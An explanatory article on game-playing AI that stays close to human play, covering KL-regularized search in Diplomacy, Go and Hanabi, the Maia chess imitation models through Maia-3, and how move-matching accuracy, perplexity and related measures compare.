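# Human-regularized search and game AI built to play at human strength

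## Imitating players, searching for better moves, and combining the two

Human-regularized search chooses moves in a game by looking ahead for ones that lead to good results, as an ordinary chess engine does, while penalizing moves that a model of human play rates as unlikely. The larger the designer makes the penalty, the more the program plays like people and the less it plays purely to win. Researchers at Meta AI used this method to build the agents Diplodocus and Cicero for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of shifting alliances, and related programs exist for chess, Go and the cooperative card game Hanabi.

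Some related systems, such as the chess models Maia and Allie, are instead meant to make the moves that a player of a given strength would make, including mistakes. A club player gets little useful practice from an opponent that never errs, and not much more from one whose errors are unlike a person's.

Both kinds of work raise the question of whether a system plays worse when it stays close to human moves. The experiments do not support a simple yes, even though programs are now far stronger than people at chess and Go, and the strongest ones did not get there by playing like people. Understanding the experiments requires a few concepts and one formula.

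### Policies, values and look-ahead

A policy gives each available move in a position a probability. A value function estimates the result a player can expect from a position, for instance on a scale where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. In principle, as Plaat (2026) explains in *Learning to Play*, a program could calculate the exact value of every position by working backwards from finished games, whose results are known. In chess and Go the tree of possible continuations is far too large for that, so programs look ahead some distance and estimate the value of the positions where they stop. Plaat finds this combination of search and evaluation in a 1952 paper by Alan Turing.

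*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that uses a single neural network for both its policy and its value function. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a number for the expected result. Monte Carlo tree search then simulates many continuations from the current position. Each simulation moves down the tree, favoring moves with a high probability, good results so far and few earlier visits. When it reaches a position new to the search, the network evaluates that position, and the search averages the new value into every move along the path. After a fixed number of simulations, the program picks its move according to how often the search visited each candidate.

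Look-ahead makes a game program much stronger. The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75 percent of the time. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) rated AlphaGo Zero, the immediate predecessor of AlphaZero, with and without its search. The bare network, always playing its most probable move, was rated 3,055, and the same network with search was rated 5,185. Taken literally, that gap of 2,130 points means the bare network would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

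(Ratings only compare players within one pool. On Lichess, the free chess site that supplies much of the human data in this field, the average rating is 1525 and about a tenth of players are above 2000, on a scale that descends from Elo's. A Lichess rating of 1900 and a rating from DeepMind's Go tournament have nothing to do with each other.)

### What self-play misses

AlphaZero learned without any human games. It trained by self-play, in which the program plays against itself and uses search to choose every move. Training then adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to those the search produced, and its value estimates closer to the actual results. Because search usually finds better moves than the network alone, each round of training moves the network toward stronger play, and the improved network strengthens the next round of searches. Starting from random moves, AlphaZero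 overtook Stockfish, then the reigning computer chess champion, after four hours of training, and it lost none of the 100 games in a later match.

People have no part in this loop, and the resulting play differs from theirs. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network, with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves of strong human Go players. It predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to train. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then moved on to previously unknown variants. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues concluded that it may have been learning a different kind of strategy from the human one.

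Such moves are a nuisance for people trying to learn from the engine. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that people find them hard to understand even when they can question the engine and inspect its analysis. But the moves do not hurt the engine's results. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play of the right kind converges on a strategy that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

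Games that involve cooperation offer no such guarantee. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argue that even unlimited computing power would not provide one, because a complex game may allow any number of workable conventions for cooperating and people use only a few of them. For example, agents that learned to communicate purely by playing with one another would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the local custom about who goes first rather than its own solution, however elegant.

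Chess sites have for years weakened superhuman engines by limiting how far they look ahead. This produces opponents that people can beat, but *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) found that these engines don't make the same moves, or the same mistakes, as people. Among versions of Stockfish with different search depths, the stronger ones better predicted the moves of players at almost every level, including weak players.

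### What imitation misses

The other standard method, called behavioral cloning, is to copy people directly. Researchers collect positions from human games and train a network to put a high probability on the move the person played. The usual training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the network gave the person's move a probability of 60 percent, the penalty is about 0.5 nats; at 5 percent, it is about 3.0 nats. Training lowers the average penalty over millions of positions, and the result is called an imitation policy.

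A policy trained to imitate strong players often plays worse than they do. According to Jacob and colleagues, the Maia model trained on Lichess players rated 1900 to 1999 plays hundreds of rating points below them. In Go, imitation policies trained on the games of masters and top experts have not risen above the middle of the expert range on public servers. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* that an imitation policy often does worse than even the average player in its data.

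A more convincing explanation for why the copy is weaker than the players it imitates is that strong players calculate. The data record their moves but not the calculations behind them, and a network without search has to estimate the outcome in a single pass. The copy also inherits human mistakes, which may be part of the trouble, but that alone would not make it weaker than the people who made them. Two observations fit the calculation explanation. The shortfall grows with the strength of the players, since each successive Maia model improves by much less than the players it copies. The strongest Maia model also keeps up in bullet chess, where each side has about a minute for the entire game and people have to rely on intuition too. These observations don't prove the explanation, but it would be odd for both to hold if calculation played no part.

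The error is reversed at the bottom of the scale, where the weakest Maia models appear to play better than the people they imitate, at least when they nearly always choose their most probable move. Weak players blunder in different ways, so a policy that plays the most common choice leaves out most of their individual blunders. Imitation therefore produces a narrower range of skill than human players have, because the models are too weak at the top and too strong at the bottom.

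### Measuring likeness to human play

The most common measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a model's most likely move is the one the human played. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues computed it on Lichess games. They excluded the first five moves by each side, which many players have memorized, and any move made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock.

A perfect score on this measure is out of reach. Suppose that players of a given level, in a given position, choose among three moves with probabilities 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. A model that knows these probabilities exactly will match their moves 60 percent of the time, and no model that sees only the position and the players' level can do better. This limit is lowest where play is most erratic. *Chessformer* (2026), which describes Maia-3, the newest Maia model, reports that accuracy on low-rated players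 seems to level off at around 50 percent. *Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves at present, so an accuracy in the fifties may be close to the highest possible.

The measure also ignores the probabilities a model gives to moves below its top choice. In the position just described, a model that always plays the 0.60 move gets the same score as a model with all three probabilities right. If each model's moves are instead drawn at random from its probabilities, the correct model scores worse than the one that always plays the 0.60 move. It matches a human only 48.5 percent of the time (0.60² + 0.35² + 0.05²), because its moves vary as well as the human's. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) makes a related criticism, that move accuracy penalizes the natural variance of human play.

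KL divergence compares whole distributions. Write τ for the policy that serves as the reference, here a model of human play, and π for the policy under comparison. The divergence of π from τ is

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / τ(a) ),

where the sum runs over the available moves a. For each move one takes the logarithm of how many times more likely it has become, then averages these logarithms using the new policy's own probabilities. The result is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. In the three-move position, a policy that always plays the 0.60 move stands 0.51 nats from the human one. A policy that always plays the 0.05 move stands ln 20 away, or about 3 nats. If π gives any probability at all to a move that τ rules out completely, the divergence is infinite.

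### A price on departing from human play

Self-play with search is strong and foreign, while imitation is familiar and, at the upper levels, weak. Human-regularized search joins the two by writing both aims into one quantity. Jacob and colleagues and Bakhtin and colleagues use the same objective. A player should choose the policy π that maximizes

expected value of π − λ · D(π ‖ τ).

The reference τ is now the anchor policy, which is almost always an imitation policy. The regularization weight λ is the amount of value subtracted for each nat of divergence from the anchor. When λ is very large, the best policy is nearly the same as the anchor, and as λ shrinks toward zero, it becomes the policy with the highest value.

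For a single decision with known values the solution is exact, and Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, state it in one line:

π(a) is proportional to τ(a) · exp( v(a) / λ ),

where v(a) is the value of move a. In words: take the human probability of each move, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the move's value, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.

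At the best policy, shifting a small amount of probability from one move to another cannot bring any gain. So v(a) − λ · ln( π(a) / τ(a) ), a move's value minus the penalty for making it more likely, must be the same for every move. Solving for π(a) gives the formula.

For example, suppose the three moves from before are a routine recapture (human probability 0.60), a pawn push (0.35) and a piece sacrifice (0.05), and search estimates their values at 0.50, 0.55 and 0.70. The best move is then one people rarely play.

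| Policy | Recapture | Pawn push | Sacrifice | Expected value | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human anchor | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.528 | 0 |
| λ = 1 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.530 | 0.001 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.566 | 0.23 |
| λ = 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0.699 | 2.96 |
| Always sacrifice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.700 | 3.00 |

At λ = 1 the search has almost no effect on the policy, and at λ = 0.02 the human model has almost none. Both matter at λ = 0.1, where the expected value rises by about 0.04 and the policy diverges from the anchor by 0.23 nats. After subtracting the penalty of 0.1 per nat, this policy scores 0.544. Staying with the anchor scores 0.528, and always playing the sacrifice scores only 0.40 because its penalty is 0.30.

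People prefer the recapture to the sacrifice by 12 to 1. The sacrifice is worth 0.20 more, which at λ = 0.1 multiplies its odds relative to the recapture by e², or about 7.4, and reduces the preference to roughly 1.6 to 1. The pawn push is worth only 0.05 more than the recapture, so its odds rise by a factor of just 1.65. The combined policy therefore stays close to human play unless the search finds a large difference in value between moves.

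At λ = 0.1 the sacrifice is nearly five times as likely as it is among people, but the recapture is still the most likely move, so move-matching accuracy in this position has not changed. A policy can therefore become stronger, by its own value estimates, without scoring lower on the standard measure of similarity to human play. Accuracy drops suddenly just below λ = 0.093, when the pawn push becomes the most likely move. Below about 0.077, the sacrifice becomes the most likely move.

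The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the values. AlphaZero counts a loss as −1 and a win as +1, which doubles every difference in the example, so on that scale λ would have to be 0.2 to produce the same policy as λ = 0.1 does here. The same λ in Diplomacy and Hanabi therefore does not represent the same amount of human likeness.

Some real systems also depart from the one-line solution. Grill and colleagues showed that the usual selection rule of Monte Carlo tree search in chess and Go already contains an implicit penalty of this kind, with the two policies in the divergence swapped. In Diplomacy, everyone moves at once and the value of a move depends on what the others do, so an iterative algorithm has to find all the policies together. Jacob and colleagues did not find the exact form of the penalty critical, as long as the search had a reasonable one. Hu and colleagues use the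 one-line formula unchanged to sample moves in Hanabi, along with a variant that plays the top-scoring move.

In theory, the regularized policy never has a lower expected value than the anchor, because it can always stay with the anchor and incur no penalty. Its expected value also stays below that of the best move as long as λ is above zero and the anchor leaves some probability on inferior moves. λ sets how much expected value the policy gives up to stay close to human play.

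But this holds only if the values are right, and they are estimates from a network and a limited search. In games with several players, they also depend on assumptions about what the other players will do. Suppose the sacrifice is unsound and really worth 0.40. A program that always plays the move its search rates highest then scores 0.40. The policy at λ = 0.1 still scores about 0.495, because the anchor kept most of the probability on moves that people play.

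## Maia: chess models trained to make human moves

A search that penalizes moves people are unlikely to play needs a model of human play. In chess, that model is usually Maia, a series of policies trained to imitate human moves, from a group centered on the University of Toronto. The group built them as sparring partners and teaching aids rather than for use in search. On their own, the models pick moves without looking ahead, so their performance shows how well imitation works without search.

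### Why a weakened engine is not a weak player

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg first tested an easier alternative, which was to weaken an ordinary engine by limiting its search depth. They ran 15 versions of Stockfish, with depths from 1 to 15, on positions from Lichess games and recorded each version's move. The positions were divided into nine sets of about 500,000, one for each hundred-point rating band from 1100 to 1900.

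The engines matched the human move 33 to 41 percent of the time. Every version, even the one with a depth of 1, predicted 1900-rated players better than 1100-rated ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the shallow versions if a shallow search resembled a weak player. On the 1900 set, accuracy fell from 39.1 percent at depth 1 to 35.4 percent at depth 5, then rose to 41.1 percent at depth 15. Accuracy barely changed between depths 11 and 15, although the engines differ considerably in strength.

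This is probably because engines and people make different kinds of mistakes. A depth-limited engine checks the replies up to its depth limit and misses what comes just after. A weak player may follow one line of play quite far and still overlook a capture on the next move. Reducing the depth makes the engine lose more games, but it doesn't make the engine overlook captures in that way.

Another way to get a weak opponent is to use an early training snapshot of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source reconstruction of AlphaZero. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tried eight snapshots from one training run. The strong ones matched human moves up to 46 percent of the time, more often than any Stockfish, while one of the weakest never got above 26.3 percent. But no snapshot predicted one level of player much better than another. One matched 40 percent of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or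 1900. Early snapshots are weak because their play is still close to random, unlike that of human beginners.

### Nine networks for nine rating bands

The original Maia (2020) uses the same type of network as Leela but learns from human games. Its policy output learns to predict the move a person made instead of the one search ranks highest, and its value output predicts the result of the human game. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine such networks, one per rating band, on 12 million games each. Leela can go from random moves to superhuman play on that many games, so the networks were not short of data. Each network plays the move it rates most probable. Adding even a small tree search made the predictions of human moves worse.

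Maia's accuracy peaks at 50.8 percent for the 1100 network and 52.9 percent for the 1900 network. Each network is most accurate close to the rating band it was trained on, usually slightly above it, and gets steadily worse for players rated further above or below that peak. Maia's lowest accuracy on the nine test sets is 46 percent, when the 1900 network predicts the moves of 1100-rated players. This equals the best result of any Stockfish or Leela version.

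That pattern suggests that weak players' mistakes are not purely random. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020), the developers' announcement, points out that weak play might have consisted of good moves with random blunders mixed in. No model could then have learned what an 1100-rated player does differently, because random blunders are unpredictable. In one of the announcement's examples, White can push a pawn to attack the black queen, a tempting move that gives away most of White's advantage. The networks for 1100 to 1400 predict the push, which the player made, while those for 1500 and above predict the correct pawn capture. Even when players make the worst mistakes, such as leaving a queen where the opponent can take it for nothing, Maia predicts the exact move about a quarter of the time.

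The nine networks also often choose the same moves. The 1100 and 1900 networks agree in 65 percent of positions, and networks two bands apart agree in about 79 percent. As far as these models capture it, most of the difference between weak and fairly strong players lies in the 35 percent of positions where the 1100 and 1900 networks disagree.

### Maia-2: one network for all levels

Training nine networks separately can produce inconsistencies that accuracy scores don't measure. Each network has its own errors, so together they may predict that players find the right move at 1300, miss it at 1400 and find it again at 1500. People rarely improve like that, and a teaching tool needs a believable account of what a player will learn next.

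*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as input, an approach called skill conditioning. It sorts ratings into 11 bands and learns an embedding, a list of numbers, to represent each band. The first part of the network turns the position into a set of features without using the ratings. The next part uses attention, a mechanism that sets how much weight each feature gets, and includes both players' embeddings when calculating those weights. The same features can therefore count differently for a beginner and an expert. Removing the ratings from the attention step lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

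The original Maia learned only from games between players in the same rating band. To include the opponent's rating in Maia-2, Tang and colleagues also used games between unequal players, which they sampled more heavily because they are rare. Their final training set held 169 million games. Changing the opponent's rating altered Maia-2's chosen move in at most 6 percent of positions, compared with up to 22 percent for the player's own rating.

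Maia-2's predictions are far more consistent across rating levels than the older networks'. Tang and colleagues counted the positions in which the probability of the correct move rises at every step up the rating scale. These made up about 1 percent of positions for the older networks and 27 percent for Maia-2. In most positions, Maia-2's probability still falls at least once. Some of these drops may reflect how people actually play, since the training does not force the probability to rise.

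Maia-2 is only slightly more accurate than the earlier Maia networks when the best of those tested is used for each of Tang and colleagues' three groups of players. Maia-2 averaged 53.3 percent and the Maia networks 52.4, a lead of 0.8 points. The paper reports a lead of almost 2 points because it compares Maia-2 with the Maia 1500 network alone, which averaged 51.4 percent across players of every level. Maia-2 improved more in perplexity, a measure based on the probability a model gave to the human move, whether or not that move was its first choice. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to pick among four equally likely moves. Maia-2 averaged 4.07, and the best single Maia network 4.67.

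### Maia-3: squares, earlier positions and two embeddings

Maia-3, introduced in the paper *Chessformer* (2026), is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. A transformer works on a series of units called tokens and uses attention to pass information between them. In Maia-3, each of the 64 squares is a token, and the token's input records which piece, if any, stands there.

A transformer also needs information about how its tokens are related. In text, the distance between tokens works well enough, but on a chessboard a bishop can move between opposite corners in one move if the diagonal is open. Maia-3 therefore uses the whole position to calculate an extra attention weight for every pair of squares, so the weights can change as pieces leave the board and pawns block lines. In a small version of the model, this raised accuracy by about 0.7 points over simpler schemes.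 The output is also based on pairs of squares, with a score for each combination of starting square and destination.

Ratings enter as a blend of two learned embeddings, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000. For a rating k, the network receives

e(k) = γ · e(weak) + (1 − γ) · e(strong), with γ = (5000 − k) / 5000.

Maia-3 represents a 1500-rated player as a blend of 70 percent weak and 30 percent strong, and a 1600-rated player as 68 percent weak and 32 percent strong. Its input therefore changes gradually with rating, whereas Maia-2 uses the same embedding for everyone in a rating band and switches to another at the band's edge. Maia-3 receives one blend for the player to move and another for the opponent.

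*Chessformer* compares the three generations on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, a set that came from the developers of Allie, another imitation model.

| Model | Parameters | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (network nearest the player's rating) | 92 million in all | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | 56.6% |
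| Maia-3, full size | 79 million | 57.1% |

The small improvement from Maia to Maia-2 depends on how the benchmark is set up. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) ran both models on their own version and got 50.4 percent for Maia and 52.3 percent for Maia-2. The improvement from Maia-2 to Maia-3 is too large for differences in set-up to explain. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, scored 53.7 percent on the 884,049 positions, higher than both Maia and Maia-2.

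Maia-3 scores 5.1 points higher than Maia-2. A small Maia-3 scores 54.0 percent when it receives only the current position and 55.4 percent when it also receives the previous seven, so the history of the game accounts for about 1.4 points of the lead. Enlarging the network raises the score to 57.1 percent, adding about 1.7 points. The other 2 points come from some mixture of the new design and different training data, which the comparison doesn't separate.

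Earlier moves can help predict a person's next move because people follow plans. A player who has just used two moves to bring a knight toward the enemy king will probably continue. The best move, however, depends only on the current position, apart from a few rules such as those on repetition. Tang and colleagues left history out of Maia-2 because they expected its effect to be small, and because a model without it trains faster and can handle puzzles, which have no earlier moves. The Maia-3 result suggests that this choice lowered Maia-2's accuracy by more than a point. In the original Maia, including the previous 12 half-moves had added about 3 points. (*Chessformer* lists that model as using no history, which contradicts McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's own description.) Increasing the history from 7 earlier positions to 31 brought no further gain.

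Knowing the earlier moves in a game helps most in predicting weak players, and a larger network helps most with strong ones. *Chessformer* offers a sensible explanation. Weak play is simple but erratic, so a bigger network finds little more to learn, while a few earlier moves give some information about the player. Strong play is more consistent but has deeper reasons behind it, and a bigger network can learn more of them. For very strong players, Maia-3 beats the best earlier model without search by up to 5 points.

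### Asking for a kind of play in words

UniMaia takes a written request, which can name a playing strength, an opening or a speed of game, whereas all three Maias take ratings in a fixed form. Siu and Istead started from a strong Leela network and kept it fixed during training. They trained a second branch that combines the position with the text and adds a correction at each layer. The corrections start at zero, so before training UniMaia plays exactly like Leela. It then learns from human games how each request should change its play.

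This took about 67 million moves, compared with more than 9 billion positions for Maia-2. UniMaia matched 55.5 percent of moves in Siu and Istead's version of the blitz benchmark, where they measured 52.3 percent for Maia-2. On games with varied written requests, it matched 55.9 percent, the highest of the models they tried, but some requests named the opening, information the rating-based models didn't have. Small changes in the wording of a request can noticeably change UniMaia's play. Siu and Istead did not test it in games against people.

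When asked to play at a rating far below those in its training data, UniMaia drifts back toward stronger play. Lichess had a minimum rating of 600 for much of the period the data cover. Siu and Istead attribute the drift to the frozen network, which still plays like Leela wherever the corrections have not been trained to override it.

### Predicting moves is not the same as playing at a rating

The weakest Maia seems to outplay the people it imitates, because always choosing the most common move averages out their individual blunders. Suppose 55 percent of players at that level find the sound move in a position, and the other 45 percent make nine different blunders, 5 percent each. A model that always plays its most probable move will play the sound one every time. Over ten such positions, a person blunders four or five times on average and the model never does, even though its probabilities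 are exactly right.

Averaging makes the mistakes that most players share more frequent. In the pawn-push example above, the model for a weak player makes the tempting mistake every time, while some real players would avoid it.

Whether averaging makes a model stronger therefore depends on which kind of mistake is more common, and the evidence suggests that individual mistakes are. If Maia's first choice matches a quarter of people's worst blunders, it would have played a different move in the other three quarters. That move might also have been bad, but a position rarely offers many moves as bad as losing a queen. Maia-2's first choice also changes in at most 22 percent of positions when the player's rating changes, so its weakest setting must usually play the same moves as its strongest. This evidence from predicted moves is indirect and doesn't measure how many rating points averaging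 adds over a game.

Averaging should help at the 1900 level too, since players there also make individual mistakes. But the Maia 1900 network plays worse than 1900-rated players in all but very fast games, so its lack of calculation must hurt it more than averaging helps. It keeps up with them in bullet chess even though McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left bullet games out of its training data.

An obvious remedy is to draw each move at random according to the model's probabilities. In the example with nine blunders, the model would then blunder 45 percent of the time, as people do. *Maia-3*, the engine released by the Toronto group's laboratory, CSSLab, has a temperature setting for this. At 0 it always plays the most probable move, and higher values make less probable moves more frequent.

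Choosing moves at random from the network's probabilities sometimes produces moves that no player of the chosen strength would consider, because the network gives each of them a small probability. If such moves have a combined probability of 2 percent on each turn, the chance of playing at least one in a 40-move game is 55 percent. For a model of strong players, one may be enough to lose. The engine has a second setting that cuts off the least likely moves, but too severe a cut also removes the rare blunders that real players make. Higher move-matching accuracy does not guarantee a true 1500-rated opponent, so someone who wants one has to adjust these settings and check the results in actual games.

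The main evidence from live play is about enjoyment, not strength. Tang and colleagues ran bots on Lichess and randomly assigned each challenger to play Maia or Maia-2. Players asked for a rematch 40.3 percent of the time against Maia and 41.2 percent against Maia-2.

### Models of a single player

Some of the apparent randomness in the moves of a rating band comes from differences between individual players. One 1500-rated player may habitually trade queens where another avoids it. A model of the whole band can only split its probability between the two choices, while a model of one player can favor the choice that player usually makes.

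The first models of individual players were made by continuing to train a Maia network on one player's games. According to Maia Chess, the best of them predicted up to 65 percent of their player's moves. But Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Imitate with Less* that this method needed around 5,000 games per person. With 1,000 games, the resulting model was worse than the Maia network it started from. Five thousand games take roughly 1,000 hours to play, and fewer than 1 percent of Lichess players have played that many.

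Their own system, Maia4All, models an individual player from about 20 games. It starts from Maia-2, whose 11 embeddings each describe a rating band, and adapts it in two stages. First, Tang and colleagues chose frequent players at every level as prototypes, gave each an embedding, and retrained the model on their games. This helps the network distinguish between individuals as well as between levels. For a new player, a second network then compares the player's moves with those of the prototypes and blends the embeddings of the closest matches into a first estimate of the player's own embedding. Training on the new player's games adjusts only that embedding, because 20 games are too few to retrain the rest of the network safely.

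Tang and colleagues tested Maia4All on 110 players who were not among the prototypes. With 20 games per player, move-prediction accuracy rose from plain Maia-2's 51.5 percent to 53.2 percent, and with 500 games it reached only 53.7 percent. Without the prototype stage, 20 games raised Maia-2's accuracy only to 51.9 percent. The improvement is modest, and accuracy remains well below the 65 percent that the older method reached for its best-predicted players.

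Given about 20 of a player's games, the same prototype-matching network could also pick that player out of 1,100 candidates 89 percent of the time. So players have stable habits that a model of their rating band averages out, even if knowing those habits only slightly helps predict any single move.

### What top-move accuracy leaves out

Nearly all these comparisons use move-matching accuracy, which ignores the probabilities a model gives to moves other than its first choice. Perplexity takes them into account. In the earlier position where players choose among three moves with probabilities 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, a model with exactly those probabilities has a perplexity of 2.3. An overconfident model that gives the moves 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has the same accuracy but a perplexity of 3.5.

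Siu and Istead also report expected accuracy, the average probability that a model assigns to the human move. A second version of UniMaia, also trained to predict thinking time and resignations, has slightly lower top-move accuracy than the first in the blitz benchmark (54.7 percent against 55.5) but higher expected accuracy (43.8 against 42.2). However, expected accuracy rewards overconfidence in the most popular move. In the three-move position, the overconfident model scores 56 percent and the correct one 48.5. Perplexity is a better measure of how well a model captures the spread of human choices.

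*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) proposes a different measure, which compares the overall pattern of a player's moves with a model's instead of comparing them position by position. It represents each move by the board before and after it, compresses this to a point on a two-dimensional map, and divides the map into a 15-by-15 grid. The player's moves and the model's moves each form a distribution over the grid cells. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is the average of each one's KL divergence from their midpoint. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no cells.

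The study applied this to 16 leading players, including Fischer, Karpov and Kasparov, with versions of Maia-2 adapted to each. Separate samples of the same player's games differed by at most 0.069, while samples from different players differed by at least 0.101, so the measure can distinguish players. Divergence and accuracy gave opposite rankings in one comparison. Adding a tree search to the adapted models cut their average accuracy from 45.5 to 26.3 percent but improved the divergence from 0.141 to 0.101.

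That reversal is weak evidence that the searching models played more like the champions. A model can put the right share of its moves in each of the 225 cells while predicting the wrong move in most positions, and the 26 percent accuracy suggests that something like this happened. The study warns that search may only have smoothed the distribution. Even at 0.101, the imitations were on average as far from their players as the two most similar players in the sample were from each other.

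## Tree search held close to human play in chess and Go

Two results so far suggest that looking ahead makes a model less human. Even a small tree search made the original Maia networks worse at predicting moves, and search cut the accuracy of the models of individual champions by 19 points. Jacob and colleagues took the same Maia networks and found the opposite. With one constant set to a suitable value, tree search made the networks much stronger and also better at predicting human moves. A Go network improved in the same way. (Their paper goes on to Diplomacy, where everyone moves at once and the search needs a different algorithm.)

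### How the search decides where to look

At each position it passes through, a simulation in Monte Carlo tree search follows the move a with the highest score, where the score is

Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average value of earlier simulations that tried the move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. τ(a) is the network's probability for the move, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it in this position, and N is the sum of n(a) over all moves. The designer chooses c, the exploration constant.

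The second term is a bonus for likely moves that the search has rarely visited. A move's bonus shrinks each time the search visits it and grows slowly as the search visits other moves.

In the earlier position, people play the recapture, the pawn push and the piece sacrifice with probabilities 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. On the new scale, the moves' values are 0, 0.10 and 0.40. If c is 2 and the search has tried the moves 9, 5 and 2 times, their scores are 0.48, 0.57 and 0.53, so the next simulation tries the pawn push. That visit lowers the push's score to 0.51, so the following simulation tries the sacrifice, whose high value makes up for how rarely people play it.

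After the simulations, each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in the program's policy. The program can play the most visited move or pick one at random using these probabilities.

### The penalty inside the formula

AlphaZero's designers wrote this rule by hand to make the search efficient. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* showed that it also approximately solves an optimization problem. The visit shares approach the policy π that maximizes

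expected value of π − λ · D(τ ‖ π), with λ = c · √N / (|A| + N),

where |A| is the number of legal moves.

If π(a) increases slightly, the objective changes at the rate Q(a) + λ · τ(a) / π(a). Grill and colleagues define the visit share as π(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (|A| + N), adding one visit per move to avoid dividing by zero. Substituting that share and the formula for λ into the rate cancels |A| + N and leaves exactly the selection score. Each simulation therefore goes to the move whose next visit would improve the objective fastest.

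At the best policy, all moves have the same score, α. The solution is π(a) = λ · τ(a) / (α − Q(a)), with α set so that the probabilities add up to one.

The divergence takes the anchor and the new policy in the opposite order from the penalty used in Diplomacy, which changes how it treats rare moves. The Diplomacy penalty is high when a policy often plays moves that people seldom choose, while the tree-search penalty is high when a policy neglects moves that people do choose. With λ at 0.29 in the three-move position, the tree-search solution gives the sacrifice 32 percent, compared with 16 percent under the earlier one-line formula. Tree search therefore shifts more readily to a good move that people overlook, but its exact solution always leaves some probability on every move that people play.

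The same rule applies throughout the tree, including at the opponent's turns, so a search built on a human model gives extra weight to the replies a person would likely make. The value it assigns to a move partly reflects how the move would fare against a human opponent, who may miss the best reply.

More search weakens the penalty, because once the visits outnumber the legal moves, λ shrinks as N grows, eventually in proportion to 1/√N. In a chess position with 30 legal moves and c at 2, λ is about 0.18 after 49 visits and 0.03 after 4,900, so the longer search relies far less on the model of human play. Keeping λ at 0.18 after 4,900 visits would require raising c to about 12.5. We therefore can't tell much from c about how closely an engine follows human play unless we also know how much it searches.

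With few simulations, the visit shares only roughly match the exact solution. Grill and colleagues show that, if the solution stays fixed during the search, no move's share can be off by more than (|A| − 1) / (|A| + N), where |A| is the number of moves and N is the number of visits. With 30 moves and 49 visits, the worst-case bound is about 37 percentage points. In their tests on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, replacing the visit shares with the exact solution helped a great deal at 5 simulations per move but only slightly at 50.

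### Fifty simulations on top of a human model

For chess, Jacob and colleagues used the Maia networks for players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900 without retraining them. Each network supplied the move probabilities and the position values. For Go, they trained their own network on about 73,000 professional games played from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on about 6,500 games from 2015 and 2016. Without search, the Go network matched 57.8 percent of the professionals' moves, about the same as the best earlier imitation model.

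They then ran 50 simulations per position with five values of c and counted how often the most visited move matched the person's move. To measure strength, they played 1,000 games at each setting between a network with search and the same network without it. These games used only the Maia 1900 network and the Go network. Draws count as half a win in the table.

| Exploration constant c | Maia 1100 accuracy | Maia 1500 accuracy | Maia 1900 accuracy | Maia 1900 win rate | Go accuracy | Go win rate |
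|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

As c decreases, accuracy in predicting the moves of 1900-rated chess players and Go professionals rises until c reaches 2 and then falls, while the program's win rate keeps rising. At c = 1, the program beats its own network in more than 90 percent of games in both chess and Go, and still predicts human moves better than the network does.

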